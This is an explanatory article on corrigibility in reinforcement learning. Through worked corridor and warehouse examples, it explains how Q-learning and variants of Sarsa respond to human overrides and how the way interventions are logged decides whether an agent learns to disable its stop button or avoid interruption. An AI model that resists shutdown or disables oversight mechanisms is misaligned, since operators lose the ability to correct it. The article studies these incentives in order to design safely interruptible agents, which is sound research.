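# Corrigibility in reinforcement learning: how different algorithms respond to human intervention

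## Reinforcement learning and the problem of human intervention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than from worked examples of the right behaviour. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that produces a higher total over time. Researchers call the program an agent, whether it moves a robot arm or plays a board game.

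People who supervise a learning agent sometimes need to stop it or replace the action it chose. The agent keeps learning during these interventions, so they become part of its experience. Some algorithms produce an agent that behaves as if nobody had ever intervened, while others produce one that avoids interventions, if necessary by disabling its off switch. This difference matters for corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, including shutdown and changes to its goal, without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it.

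### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, use the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in some state, which here is the charge of its battery, high or low. It picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go home and recharge. It then receives a reward, which is a single number: 1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 for going home to recharge. The robot then enters a new state, and the cycle repeats.

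Searching on a low battery may, by chance, leave the battery low or drain it completely. The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor, which is explained below. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

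A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. The agent's task is to find one with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a robot that finds one can now, none at the next step, two at the step after that and nothing more has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

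A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, from taking a given action in a given state. Searching on a low battery may bring in a can immediately but have a lower Q-value than recharging, because the robot might need to be rescued. A Q-value also depends on what the agent does afterwards. A search that leaves the battery low is worth more if the robot will then recharge than if it will keep searching until the battery runs out. The agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them as it learns. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally takes a random one so that it can learn about the alternatives.

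### Two ways to update an estimate

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms for correcting Q-values. Both keep a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and landed in state s′. Both algorithms now adjust the entry for s and a, and they do it like this:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

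Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning and Sarsa both move the old estimate a small part of the way (the step size α, say a tenth) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of an action in the new state. The only difference is that Q-learning uses the best action available in that state, whereas Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is named after the data its update needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

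A made-up example shows that that one term can determine whether the same experience raises or lowers an estimate. The can-collecting robot searches on a high battery, finds two cans, and ends up with a low battery. Its current estimate for searching on a high battery is 7. For the low battery, its estimates are 6 for recharging, 4 for waiting and 3 for searching. Recharging looks best, but the robot makes one of its random moves and searches. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning's target is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, which raises the estimate for searching on a high battery from 7 to 7.04. Sarsa's target is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, which lowers it to 6.77. Sarsa's update would be the same if a person with a remote control had forced the second search.

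Sutton and Barto show how this affects behaviour over many trials. In their cliff-walking task, an agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the direct route. Every step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Under both algorithms, the agent moved at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent occasionally fell off because of its random moves. Sarsa's estimates took those moves into account, so it learned a longer path, well away from the edge, and collected more reward during training. If the randomness fades out over time, both algorithms end up on the shortest path. Sarsa's sensitivity to random moves is useful in ordinary use, but it becomes a concern when the disruptions come from a human pressing stop, because the agent may learn to avoid situations where it is likely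 to be stopped.

The textbook terms for this contrast are off-policy and on-policy. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn the value of a policy other than the one generating the data. An on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Agents do not divide neatly into off-policy ones that ignore human intervention and on-policy ones that learn to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that one natural way of extending Sarsa to intervention is on-policy but still ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

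Some algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate how good each action is, and derive a policy from them. Others search for a good policy directly by trying variations and keeping those that raise the total reward.

### The robot that stays indoors

The best-known illustration of the problem of intervention is the warehouse robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because it matters more to the owners. But it rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a human has to shut it down and carry it indoors. The robot gets no reward for that trip.

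If we treat each trip as a single choice and ignore the time it takes to get outside, going out is worth 1 and staying in to sort is worth 0.6 in the task the designers intended. Once half of the trips end in a shutdown, going out is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from this experience will come to prefer sorting, even on dry days if it cannot tell the weather before it leaves.

Much of the worry about reinforcement learning concerns badly written reward functions, and Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In the warehouse, the reward function correctly ranks carrying above sorting, and the operator is right to fetch the robot out of the rain, but the robot's experience includes the operator's visits as though they were part of the job, like the distance to the door. Orseau and Armstrong want these visits treated as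 external to the task. How interventions are recorded in the agent's experience therefore matters as much as which algorithm learns from it.

Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way to avoid interruption, but the robot could learn to disable the stop button through the same process. Suppose one of its random moves happens to block the operator's way to the button. That trip lasts longer and brings more reward, so the robot's estimates for the actions that led up to it rise. The robot then repeats those actions more often, and they continue to bring more reward. It can learn this without any notion of what a button is or what shutdown means.

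An agent can also become biased toward seeking interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and the can-collecting robot shows how seeking might arise. A rescue leaves the robot with a full battery, and only the penalty of 3 discourages it from relying on rescues. Without the penalty, searching until the battery dies is always better than going home to recharge, because the robot can keep collecting cans until it stops and a person then recharges it. A less obvious kind of dependence can develop during training. Langlois and Everitt describe a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but will not be there afterwards. A policy that has learned to rely on those corrections is dangerous as soon as they stop.

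Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. If operators step in mainly when things are going badly, the remaining trips will mostly be ones that happened to go well, and risky behaviour will look better than it is.

People could also wait to intervene until the agent has finished learning. Its policy is then fixed, so they can stop it as often as they like without teaching it anything. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this, but they say the real difficulty is with agents that keep learning while they work because their environment keeps changing. These agents also learn from each interruption.

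### Which part of corrigibility this is

The wider idea comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper written mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they ask for at least four things:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
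2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

The list is still in use. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it almost unchanged before narrowing the discussion to shutdown.

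Soares and colleagues expect trouble for a different reason than the one in the warehouse case. They consider a capable agent that has been given the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running and keeps that goal, so an agent that reasons well about its situation has grounds to resist both shutdown and correction. On their account, the problem appears only once an agent is intelligent and autonomous enough to consider options like disabling its shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button. Thorstad finds the argument incomplete because an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and staying switched on could serve one of them without serving all of them taken together.

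That disagreement doesn't affect the warehouse robot, which has the correct goal and doesn't reason about shutdown at all. A table of averages is enough to keep it indoors. The learning problem is therefore narrower than the one in the 2015 paper, but it is harder to dismiss as speculation because it arises in algorithms that can be written on one line.

This section concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted, which is only part of corrigibility's requirement that an agent tolerate being turned off. When MIRI announced Orseau and Armstrong's paper in 2016, it described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility, namely indifference to people who intervene on the agent's policy, its everyday behaviour. Earlier work sought indifference to people who change the agent's goal, which requires altering the goal itself instead of the learning rule. Work on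 interruptions aims for safe interruptibility, meaning that the agent ends up with whichever policy would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

An agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted will not resist the stop button, but if the button breaks, the agent has no reason to repair it or report the fault. It therefore does not meet the request for repair in the 2015 list.

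## How an override enters the learning problem

An ordinary Markov decision process has no place for a supervisor. The agent picks an action and carries it out, and the environment responds. To model an override, we have to put it either between choice and execution or in the environment's response. The warehouse robot's shutdowns were part of the environment's response, because the action of going outside ended with no reward half the time. Orseau and Armstrong instead put shutdowns between choice and execution. In their model, the operator temporarily changes the robot's behaviour, so the robot's experience looks as though it had chosen to do something else.

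### Interruptions as a temporary change of policy

The model has a trigger, an obedience probability and an interruption policy. The trigger, I, assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. It could be 1 when a sensor finds the robot at the edge of a cliff or when an operator sends a stop signal, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy, π_INT, is what the robot follows in place of its own policy π, for instance "back away". The obedience probability, θ (theta), is the chance that the robot switches to the interruption policy when the trigger is 1. Together they turn π into a new policy:

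INT(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

The action comes from the interruption policy with probability θI(s), and otherwise from the agent's own policy. Suppose that at the cliff edge the robot's own policy is to drive forward with probability 0.8 and turn with probability 0.2. If the trigger I(s) is 1, θ is 0.9 and the interruption policy is always to back away, the robot backs away with probability 0.9, drives forward with probability 0.08 and turns with probability 0.02.

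Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it. Both θ and I are therefore part of the agent's design, not its environment. An agent that always obeys in some state may never find out what its other actions there would have led to, so Orseau and Armstrong let θ rise towards 1 as training goes on.

Because the trigger acts on the policy, it can depend on the past while the task remains a Markov decision process. For example, an operator could interrupt only robots that have already had a near miss that morning. If the same rule were part of the environment, what happens next would depend on the morning's events as well as on the current state and action, so the designer would have to add near misses to the state.

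### A model for any change to the action

Langlois and Everitt generalise this idea in the modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP. It is a standard Markov decision process plus a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. If P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a|s), nobody is interfering and the MAMDP reduces to a standard Markov decision process. Orseau and Armstrong's formula is another possible choice of P_A.

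The model distinguishes two policies that are the same in ordinary reinforcement learning. The virtual policy is the one the agent specifies before any override, and the empirical policy is the distribution of actions executed after overrides. At the cliff edge, the virtual policy goes forward with probability 0.8 and turns with probability 0.2, while the empirical policy backs away with probability 0.9, goes forward with probability 0.08 and turns with probability 0.02.

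P_A can describe a limit on the agent's actions. Suppose that when its battery is low, the can-collecting robot's policy is to search with probability 0.5, wait with probability 0.3 and recharge with probability 0.2. Its owner forbids searching in that state. Langlois and Everitt model such a rule by setting the forbidden action's probability to zero and scaling up the others until they sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for waiting and 0.4 for recharging. P_A can also describe a damaged actuator, such as a wheel that sometimes sticks, so that the robot stays still when it tries to turn left.

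P_A takes the whole policy as its input, including what the agent would do in other states, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy. Langlois and Everitt built a small test case of this kind. An agent can perform a task in a simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real), and the reward function has a flaw that it can exploit in either. When the agent enters Real, a supervisor runs its policy in Sim, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. For every action a other than Abort, this gives

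P_A(a | π, Real) = (1 − π(Exploit | Sim)) π(a | Real)

A policy that exploits the simulation 30% of the time therefore controls the agent's actions in reality only 70% of the time. Orseau and Armstrong's formula cannot express this, because it uses only the policy's probabilities in the current state.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model with separate variables for the agent's decision and the action that results after any override. In this version, the agent decides based only on the state, without seeing whether the supervisor will override its decision. It can learn about an override only afterwards, from whatever its designers log.

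### A corridor with a button

An invented task with two decisions shows how much that log matters. The agent begins at Start, where it chooses Direct or Detour. Direct gives a reward of 0 and leads to a corridor. Detour gives a reward of −1 and leads to the same corridor, but on the way the agent presses a button that disables the override. In the corridor, Go gives a reward of 10 and Wait gives 0, and either one ends the episode. Unless the agent has pressed the button, a supervisor forces Wait half the time. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), which causes no problems because every episode lasts two steps.

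The state includes whether the agent has pressed the button, so the agent keeps separate estimates for the corridor with the override on and with it off. Without that information, the agent would use the same corridor estimate for both routes, and Detour would always look worse by 1.

The designers want the agent to take Direct and tolerate the supervisor. Without the supervisor, Direct would give a reward of 10 and Detour 9. With the supervisor, an agent that always tries to Go averages 5 per episode after Direct and 9 after Detour, so it gets more reward by taking Detour and pressing the button.

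A Q-learning agent is training on the task. In one episode, it takes Direct and chooses Go, the supervisor forces Wait, and the reward is 0. The engineer has to decide whether to log Go or Wait as the action.

Suppose the engineer treats the override as a replaced action and logs Wait, the action that the agent executed. The update moves the estimate for Wait towards 0, which is correct because waiting earns no reward. The estimate for Go changes only in episodes where the agent goes, and each of those gives a reward of 10, so it settles at 10. Q-learning sets the corridor's value to that of its best action, which makes Direct worth 0 + 10 = 10 and Detour worth −1 + 10 = 9. The agent therefore takes Direct and leaves the button alone, although it collects only half the reward that its estimates predict.

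Suppose instead that the engineer treats the override as an environment event and logs Go with a reward of 0. The agent then learns about Go as an action that sometimes fails, as a search for cans sometimes does. With a step size of 0.1, one overridden episode lowers an estimate of 10 to 9, and an episode without an override then raises it to 9.1. The estimate eventually hovers around 5, where the rises and falls balance, and it settles there if the step size shrinks over time. After the agent presses the button, Go still yields a reward of 10 every time. Direct is now worth 5 and Detour 9, so the agent presses the button.

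| Q-learning's estimate | Engineer logs Wait (replaced action) | Engineer logs Go (environment event) |
|---|---|---|
| Go in the corridor, override on | 10 | 5 |
| Go in the corridor, override off | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | 10 | 5 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 |
| Route the agent learns | Direct | Detour |

Both columns use the same algorithm, rewards and supervisor. Both logs are also accurate, since the agent chose Go and ended up waiting. The designer's choice of which action to log determines whether the agent learns to disable the override. If the supervisor steps in with probability p, logging Go makes Direct worth 10(1 − p), so the button becomes the better option once p exceeds 0.1. Logging Wait keeps Direct at 10 for any p below 1.

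Results about Q-learning and interruption therefore depend on what the log records. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the agent outputs a policy, observes which action it executed, and updates the estimate for that action. They proved that, for any P_A, its estimates converge to the correct values for the task without overrides, provided that the agent keeps executing every action in every state. A supervisor who forced Wait every time would break that condition, because the agent would never execute Go with the override on. Its estimate for Go in that situation would stay at its arbitrary starting value.

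The way a programmer builds a test environment can determine how an override enters the learning problem, even if nobody discusses how to log it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a warehouse grid in which one cell has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. They point out that Orseau and Armstrong's solution relies on overriding the agent's action instead of forcing it to stay put, though the two would look identical to an onlooker.

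### What engineers log in practice

Engineers who build safety filters for robots face the same choice, usually with training performance in mind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield, a program that checks each action and substitutes a safe one where necessary. The agent learns from the executed action, but the designer must also decide how to treat the rejected one. If the rejected action is assigned the reward that followed, the agent's best policy may still propose unsafe actions and rely on the shield to correct them. The designer can instead penalize the rejected action. The shield has to stay on after training in either case, because even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

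In the corridor, punishing the agent for being overridden strengthens its incentive to press the button. If every overridden Go counts as −4 instead of 0, Go is worth (10 − 4)/2 = 3 with the override on, and the advantage of pressing the button grows from 4 to 6.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) list four records that an engineer can keep when a filter changes an action: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposed action and the executed action. They expect the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and the executed action to suit off-policy ones. Their survey covers 13 general-purpose systems that replace or adjust unsafe actions and keep one of these records. Eleven record the proposed action, six of them with a penalty, and so treat the override as an event in the environment.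 The other two record the executed action.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) give a good reason to record the proposed action. In *Recovery RL*, they train a robot with a task policy and a separate recovery policy that takes over when danger looks likely. They argue that if they logged the recovery action, the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe actions, because it would never connect its proposals with what followed. They therefore relabel each overridden step with the action that the task policy proposed. This is sensible when the robot cannot switch the recovery policy off. In the corridor, the agent can switch off the override with the button, and the same relabelling leads it to do so.

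Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use a similar pair of policies to train a robot arm to plug in a USB connector, but they store the executed transition and leave the task's reward and update rule unchanged. The task policy keeps optimising the original objective, using data skewed towards safer situations.

Logging the executed action does not by itself make an agent disregard overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that move each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. If an engineer treats the filter as part of the environment, the agent learns values for the actions it proposes. If the engineer treats it as part of the policy, the agent learns values for the corrected actions. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way.

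Changing the log did change the agent's behaviour in the corridor, because the update there was different. When the filter is part of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues also correct the next action used in the update, so the estimates account for future corrections. In the corridor, the same method would average over Go and the forced Wait, and Direct would again be worth 5. Q-learning instead values Direct at 10 because its update uses the best action in the corridor, whether or not the supervisor will allow it.

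### When an override can count as an environment event

Rewriting an override as an environment event means building a new decision process in which the supervisor is part of the scenery. Let ρ(b | s, a) be the probability that the agent executes b after proposing a in state s. The new process has these rewards and transition probabilities:

R′(s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s, a) R(s, b)

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, b)

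Each is an average over the actions that might replace the proposal. For Go in the corridor, R′ is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the value Q-learning found when the engineer logged Go. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe their recovery policy this way too. A safe proposal has its usual consequences, and an unsafe one has those of the recovery action.

Langlois and Everitt note that the rewriting works only if P_A depends on nothing about the policy except what it specifies in the current state. The supervisor who tests the agent in simulation breaks this condition, as would a corridor supervisor who reads the agent's program and forces Wait on any agent that would take Detour at Start. Two agents could be in the corridor with the override on, one of which would have taken Detour if a random move had not sent it down Direct. Both choose Go, but one receives 10 and the other 0, so no single entry for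 Go in that state can be right for both. The engineer can still log this override as a replaced action, because doing so requires only the action the agent executed, not the supervisor's reason.

If an override depends on earlier events, the state has to record them. In Leike and colleagues' grid, an agent that has been stopped once stays stopped, so what happens in a cell depends on whether the agent was stopped earlier. When Langlois and Everitt adapted the grid, they added a cell next to it. The first interruption moves the agent there, and every later step in that cell is an interruption, so the agent's position alone determines what will happen.

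An engineer cannot log some interventions as replaced actions, because none of the agent's own actions would have had the same effect. For example, an operator who picks up the warehouse robot and carries it indoors moves it in a way that no single command to its wheels could. To fit Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the operator would have to send a signal that makes the robot drive itself back inside.

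### Supervisors and worn motors

Suppose the corridor has no supervisor, but the robot has a worn motor that stalls on half of its attempts to Go. Detour still lowers the reward by 1, but it now takes the robot past an oil can that stops the stalling. The numbers are the same as before, but the designers now want the robot to take Detour. If they log each stall as Wait, Q-learning values Direct at 10, and the robot never oils its motor. It keeps earning 5 per episode when it could earn 9.

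P_A represents a supervisor's override and a mechanical fault in the same way, so an algorithm that treats all modified actions alike cannot respond correctly to both. Leike and colleagues illustrate self-damage with an agent that can drink whisky, after which it acts mostly at random. They explain that Q-learning is poorly suited to this problem because it learns which policy would be best "if it could be followed".

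Langlois and Everitt's solution is for the designer to treat supervision as a replaced action and damage as an environment event. Suppose the supervisor forces Wait half the time in the corridor and the motor also stalls on one Go in five. The robot now has three routes from Start: Direct, one past the button and one past the oil can. The last two each reduce its reward by 1. The engineer logs Wait when the supervisor steps in and Go when the motor stalls. Go is then worth 8 with a worn motor and 10 with an oiled one. Direct is therefore worth 8, the button route 7 and the oil route 9, so the robot oils its motor and leaves the button alone.

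This works only if the engineer can tell the causes apart when logging. If the supervisor stops the robot by cutting power to the motor, the software registers a command to Go and no movement, just as it does in a stall. The override is then logged as an environment event, whatever the engineer intended. Langlois and Everitt's examples of modified actions also include errors caused by compressing a policy to fit smaller hardware. An error in one state may depend on what the policy specifies in many others, and in that case no choice of log can turn it into an environment event that Q-learning could learn to avoid.

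## Algorithms that learn values: Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa

Logging the executed action sets which Q-value an update changes, but the update's target also depends on the value of an action in the next state. If a supervisor may override that next action too, the target could use the action with the highest Q-value, an action drawn from the agent's own policy, or the action the agent actually executes. Langlois and Everitt showed that this choice determines whether a value-learning algorithm ignores overrides or learns to avoid them.

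They first write down an algorithm's objective, meaning the equations its Q-values must satisfy once learning is complete, and work out which policies solve them. They then prove that the algorithm reaches a solution if one exists. The engineer logs the executed action throughout.

### Q-learning's objective

An estimate stops drifting when it equals the average of its targets. For Q-learning this means

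Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_s′ [ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and E_s′ is an average over the possible next states. The equation is called the Bellman optimality equation. The corresponding policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

P_A, the function that describes the overrides, does not appear in the equation. The reward and the next state depend on the executed action, no matter who chose it, and the maximum depends only on the table of Q-values. A supervisor who makes the robot wait changes how often the algorithm updates the entry for waiting, but not the average target of those updates. The equation is therefore the same as for the task with no supervisor, and its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides.

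That is Langlois and Everitt's whole proof, but they count the result among the more significant in their paper because it holds for every P_A, including when the supervisor inspects the entire policy. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved the same thing for interruptions.

The equation has only one solution as long as γ is below 1. Suppose two tables of Q-values differ by at most 4 in any entry. Their best Q-values for a next state then also differ by at most 4, so with γ = 0.9 the right-hand sides of the equation differ by at most 3.6. A solution equals its own right-hand side, so the gap between two different solutions could not shrink like this, and there can be only one. Repeated updates move any table towards that solution, which is why Q-learning can start from arbitrary values.

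### Two ways to extend Sarsa

Sarsa starts from a different equation, which gives the Q-values of whatever policy π the agent currently has:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_s′ E_a′∼π [ Q(s′, a′) ]

The second average is over the next action a′, weighted by the probability that π gives each action. The algorithm estimates these values and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest values, which changes the values again. This cycle can stop only when the policy already picks the highest-valued action in every state. The average over π's actions then equals the maximum, so the equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is the best available.

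When a supervisor can override the agent, the next action the agent's policy selects may differ from the one executed, so Sarsa's equation can be read in two ways. Langlois and Everitt define a version of the algorithm for each reading.

Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the virtual policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_s′ E_a′∼π(·|s′) [ Q(s′, a′) ], with π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

"Argmax" means the action with the highest value. The agent draws an action only to compute the target and need not perform it. P_A is again absent, so the earlier argument about where the values settle still applies, and the solution is the same as Q-learning's. Unlike Q-learning's update, this one does not have to search for the best next action, which is convenient when there are very many actions.

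Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the agent executed:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_s′ E_a′∼P_A(·|π, s′) [ Q(s′, a′) ], with π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

For any fixed policy, the first of these equations gives correct values for the world with overrides. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it executes a now and the supervisor continues to override actions as usual afterward. The argmax, however, picks an action as if the agent were certain to execute it. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores a possible override at the present step. The proof of optimality also fails, because the agent may not execute its highest-valued action, so the average need not equal the maximum.

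Orseau and Armstrong had already described both versions of Sarsa. In their analysis, standard Sarsa learns the value of the interrupted policy. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, is the same algorithm as Virtual Sarsa and draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead. They proved that its Q-values converge to the same table regardless of θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption.

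They used a two-state task with no button to show that standard Sarsa fails. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to the second for a reward of 1 and go on earning 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions in the second state force an unrewarded action half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if the interruptions stop after the agent's first step there. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted, like the robot that stays indoors.

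### The corridor under three updates

In the corridor task, the action Direct leads to a corridor where a supervisor forces the agent to Wait half the time. Detour disables this override but reduces the reward by 1. Suppose the agent has learned that in the corridor Go is worth 10 and Wait is worth 0, and it currently estimates the value of Direct as 8. It takes Direct and chooses Go, but the supervisor forces it to Wait.

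The reward for Direct is 0, so the target is the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the highest value in the corridor, 10, so with a step size of 0.1 its estimate for Direct rises from 8 to 8.2. Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's policy, almost certainly Go, and makes the same update. Empirical Sarsa uses Wait, which is worth 0, so its estimate falls to 7.2.

Empirical Sarsa's target for Direct is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so its estimate settles at 5 over many episodes. Detour is still worth 9 under all three algorithms.

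| | Q-learning | Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action in the target | Highest Q-value | Drawn from the virtual policy | Executed |
| Go in the corridor, override on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Route the agent learns | Direct | Direct | Detour |

These values apply once the agent no longer makes random moves. If a tenth of its moves are random, it picks Go 95% of the time, because half of its random moves are also Go. Virtual Sarsa then values Direct at 9.5 and Detour at 8.5, and Empirical Sarsa values them at 4.75 and 8.5. The routes stay the same here, but random moves would affect the route on a task like cliff walking. Virtual Sarsa would keep away from the edge because of its own random moves, but it would not account for a supervisor who sometimes pushed it towards the edge.

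All three algorithms assign Go a value of 10 even when the override is on, although an agent that chooses Go under the override averages only 5. In the original corridor, this difference doesn't lead Empirical Sarsa to a worse choice, because the supervisor forces Wait equally often whatever the agent proposes, so Go is still the best action to propose.

Empirical Sarsa can prefer a worse action when the supervisor's overrides depend on what the agent proposes. Suppose the corridor has a third action, Creep, which gives a reward of 7 and which the supervisor always permits, while the supervisor overrides only Go. Proposing Creep then earns 7, and proposing Go earns 5 on average. Empirical Sarsa still prefers Go, because its table lists 10 for Go and 7 for Creep. If there were no button, it would keep proposing Go and average 5 per episode instead of 7. Before entering the corridor, it would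 correctly estimate the value of Direct as 5, but once inside it would still propose Go.

This limits how an Empirical Sarsa agent can work against its supervisor. It will go out of its way to press a button that prevents later overrides, but it has no reason to swap its current action for one the supervisor is less likely to override.

### Why the estimates converge

Langlois and Everitt cover all three algorithms with one theorem. They write the update as

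Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

and leave open how the algorithm obtains a′. A rule Λ (lambda) supplies it, given the next state and the current table. The Q-values converge to a solution of the matching objective under these conditions:

1. The rule may change during training, but it settles down to a fixed rule.
2. The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
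3. The objective has a solution.

The condition on step sizes lets the algorithm move any distance from its starting values while making the steps small enough for chance fluctuations to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive updates of an entry satisfy it. The condition also requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, since an entry without updates has no steps to add up.

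To get the three results, only the rule has to change:

- For Q-learning, Λ picks the action with the highest Q-value from the start.
- For Virtual Sarsa, Λ draws from the agent's policy, which includes random moves at first and becomes the highest-value rule as they fade out.
- For Empirical Sarsa, Λ draws from P_A applied to the agent's policy, and settles on P_A applied to the highest-value policy.

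Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore end with the same rule and the same Q-values. Their objective always has a solution, so they always meet the third condition, but for Empirical Sarsa this condition has to be checked.

The proof tracks the error in each entry, the gap between the current estimate and the solution. Each update replaces a fraction α of the old error with the same fraction of a new one. On average, the new error is at most γ times the largest error in the table, plus a remainder that vanishes as the rule settles. The largest error therefore shrinks towards zero.

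One step in this proof assumes, without justification, that the rule supplies the same next action for the current table and the solution. When the rule picks the highest Q-value, the argument about two tables that differ by at most 4 can correctly replace this step. That argument also extends to Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, where the trigger depends only on the state. The target there is a fixed mixture of the interruption policy's average and the agent's maximum, and the difference between the tables shrinks by at least the factor γ in both parts. Orseau and Armstrong used this to prove that standard Sarsa has a single solution under interruptions. But if the overrides depend on the agent's policy in other ways, the two tables may lead to different next actions with very different values.

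According to the theorem, the solution is unique for any rule, but a supervisor who reads the agent's policy can create two solutions. Suppose the corridor supervisor forces Wait with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking Detour at Start. An agent that always takes Direct is never overridden, so it values Direct at 10 and Detour at 9. An agent that always takes Detour would be forced to wait whenever it entered the corridor with the override on, so it values Direct at 0 and Detour at 9. Neither agent has a reason to change its policy, and both tables of values solve Empirical Sarsa's objective.

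The trap remains even when some moves are random. If a tenth of the moves are random, an agent that prefers Direct values it at about 9.0 and Detour at 8.5. An agent that prefers Detour values Direct at about 0.5, because the supervisor blocks nearly all of its attempts to take Direct. Whether an Empirical Sarsa agent settles on Direct or Detour depends on what it happens to learn early on. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both end up taking Direct, and in this case disregarding the supervisor also earns them the most reward.

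All these proofs assume that the agent sees the full state and stores a separate value for each pair of state and action. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to drones that see only part of the surrounding traffic and rely on memory of earlier observations. It keeps the distinction between virtual and empirical policies but uses a policy-gradient algorithm. In its simulations, an override left less usable information in the drone's memory and raised the risk of a collision after the drone regained control. An override can therefore affect an agent's later behaviour through its memory as well as its learning rule.

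### An objective with no solution

Empirical Sarsa's objective may also have no solution at all. Langlois and Everitt prove this with a task that has one state, three actions and γ = 0.9:

- Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode.
- Action 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends the episode.
- Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state.

The supervisor steps in only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, and then forces action 2. If the policy has any chance of choosing another action, the agent executes whatever it picks.

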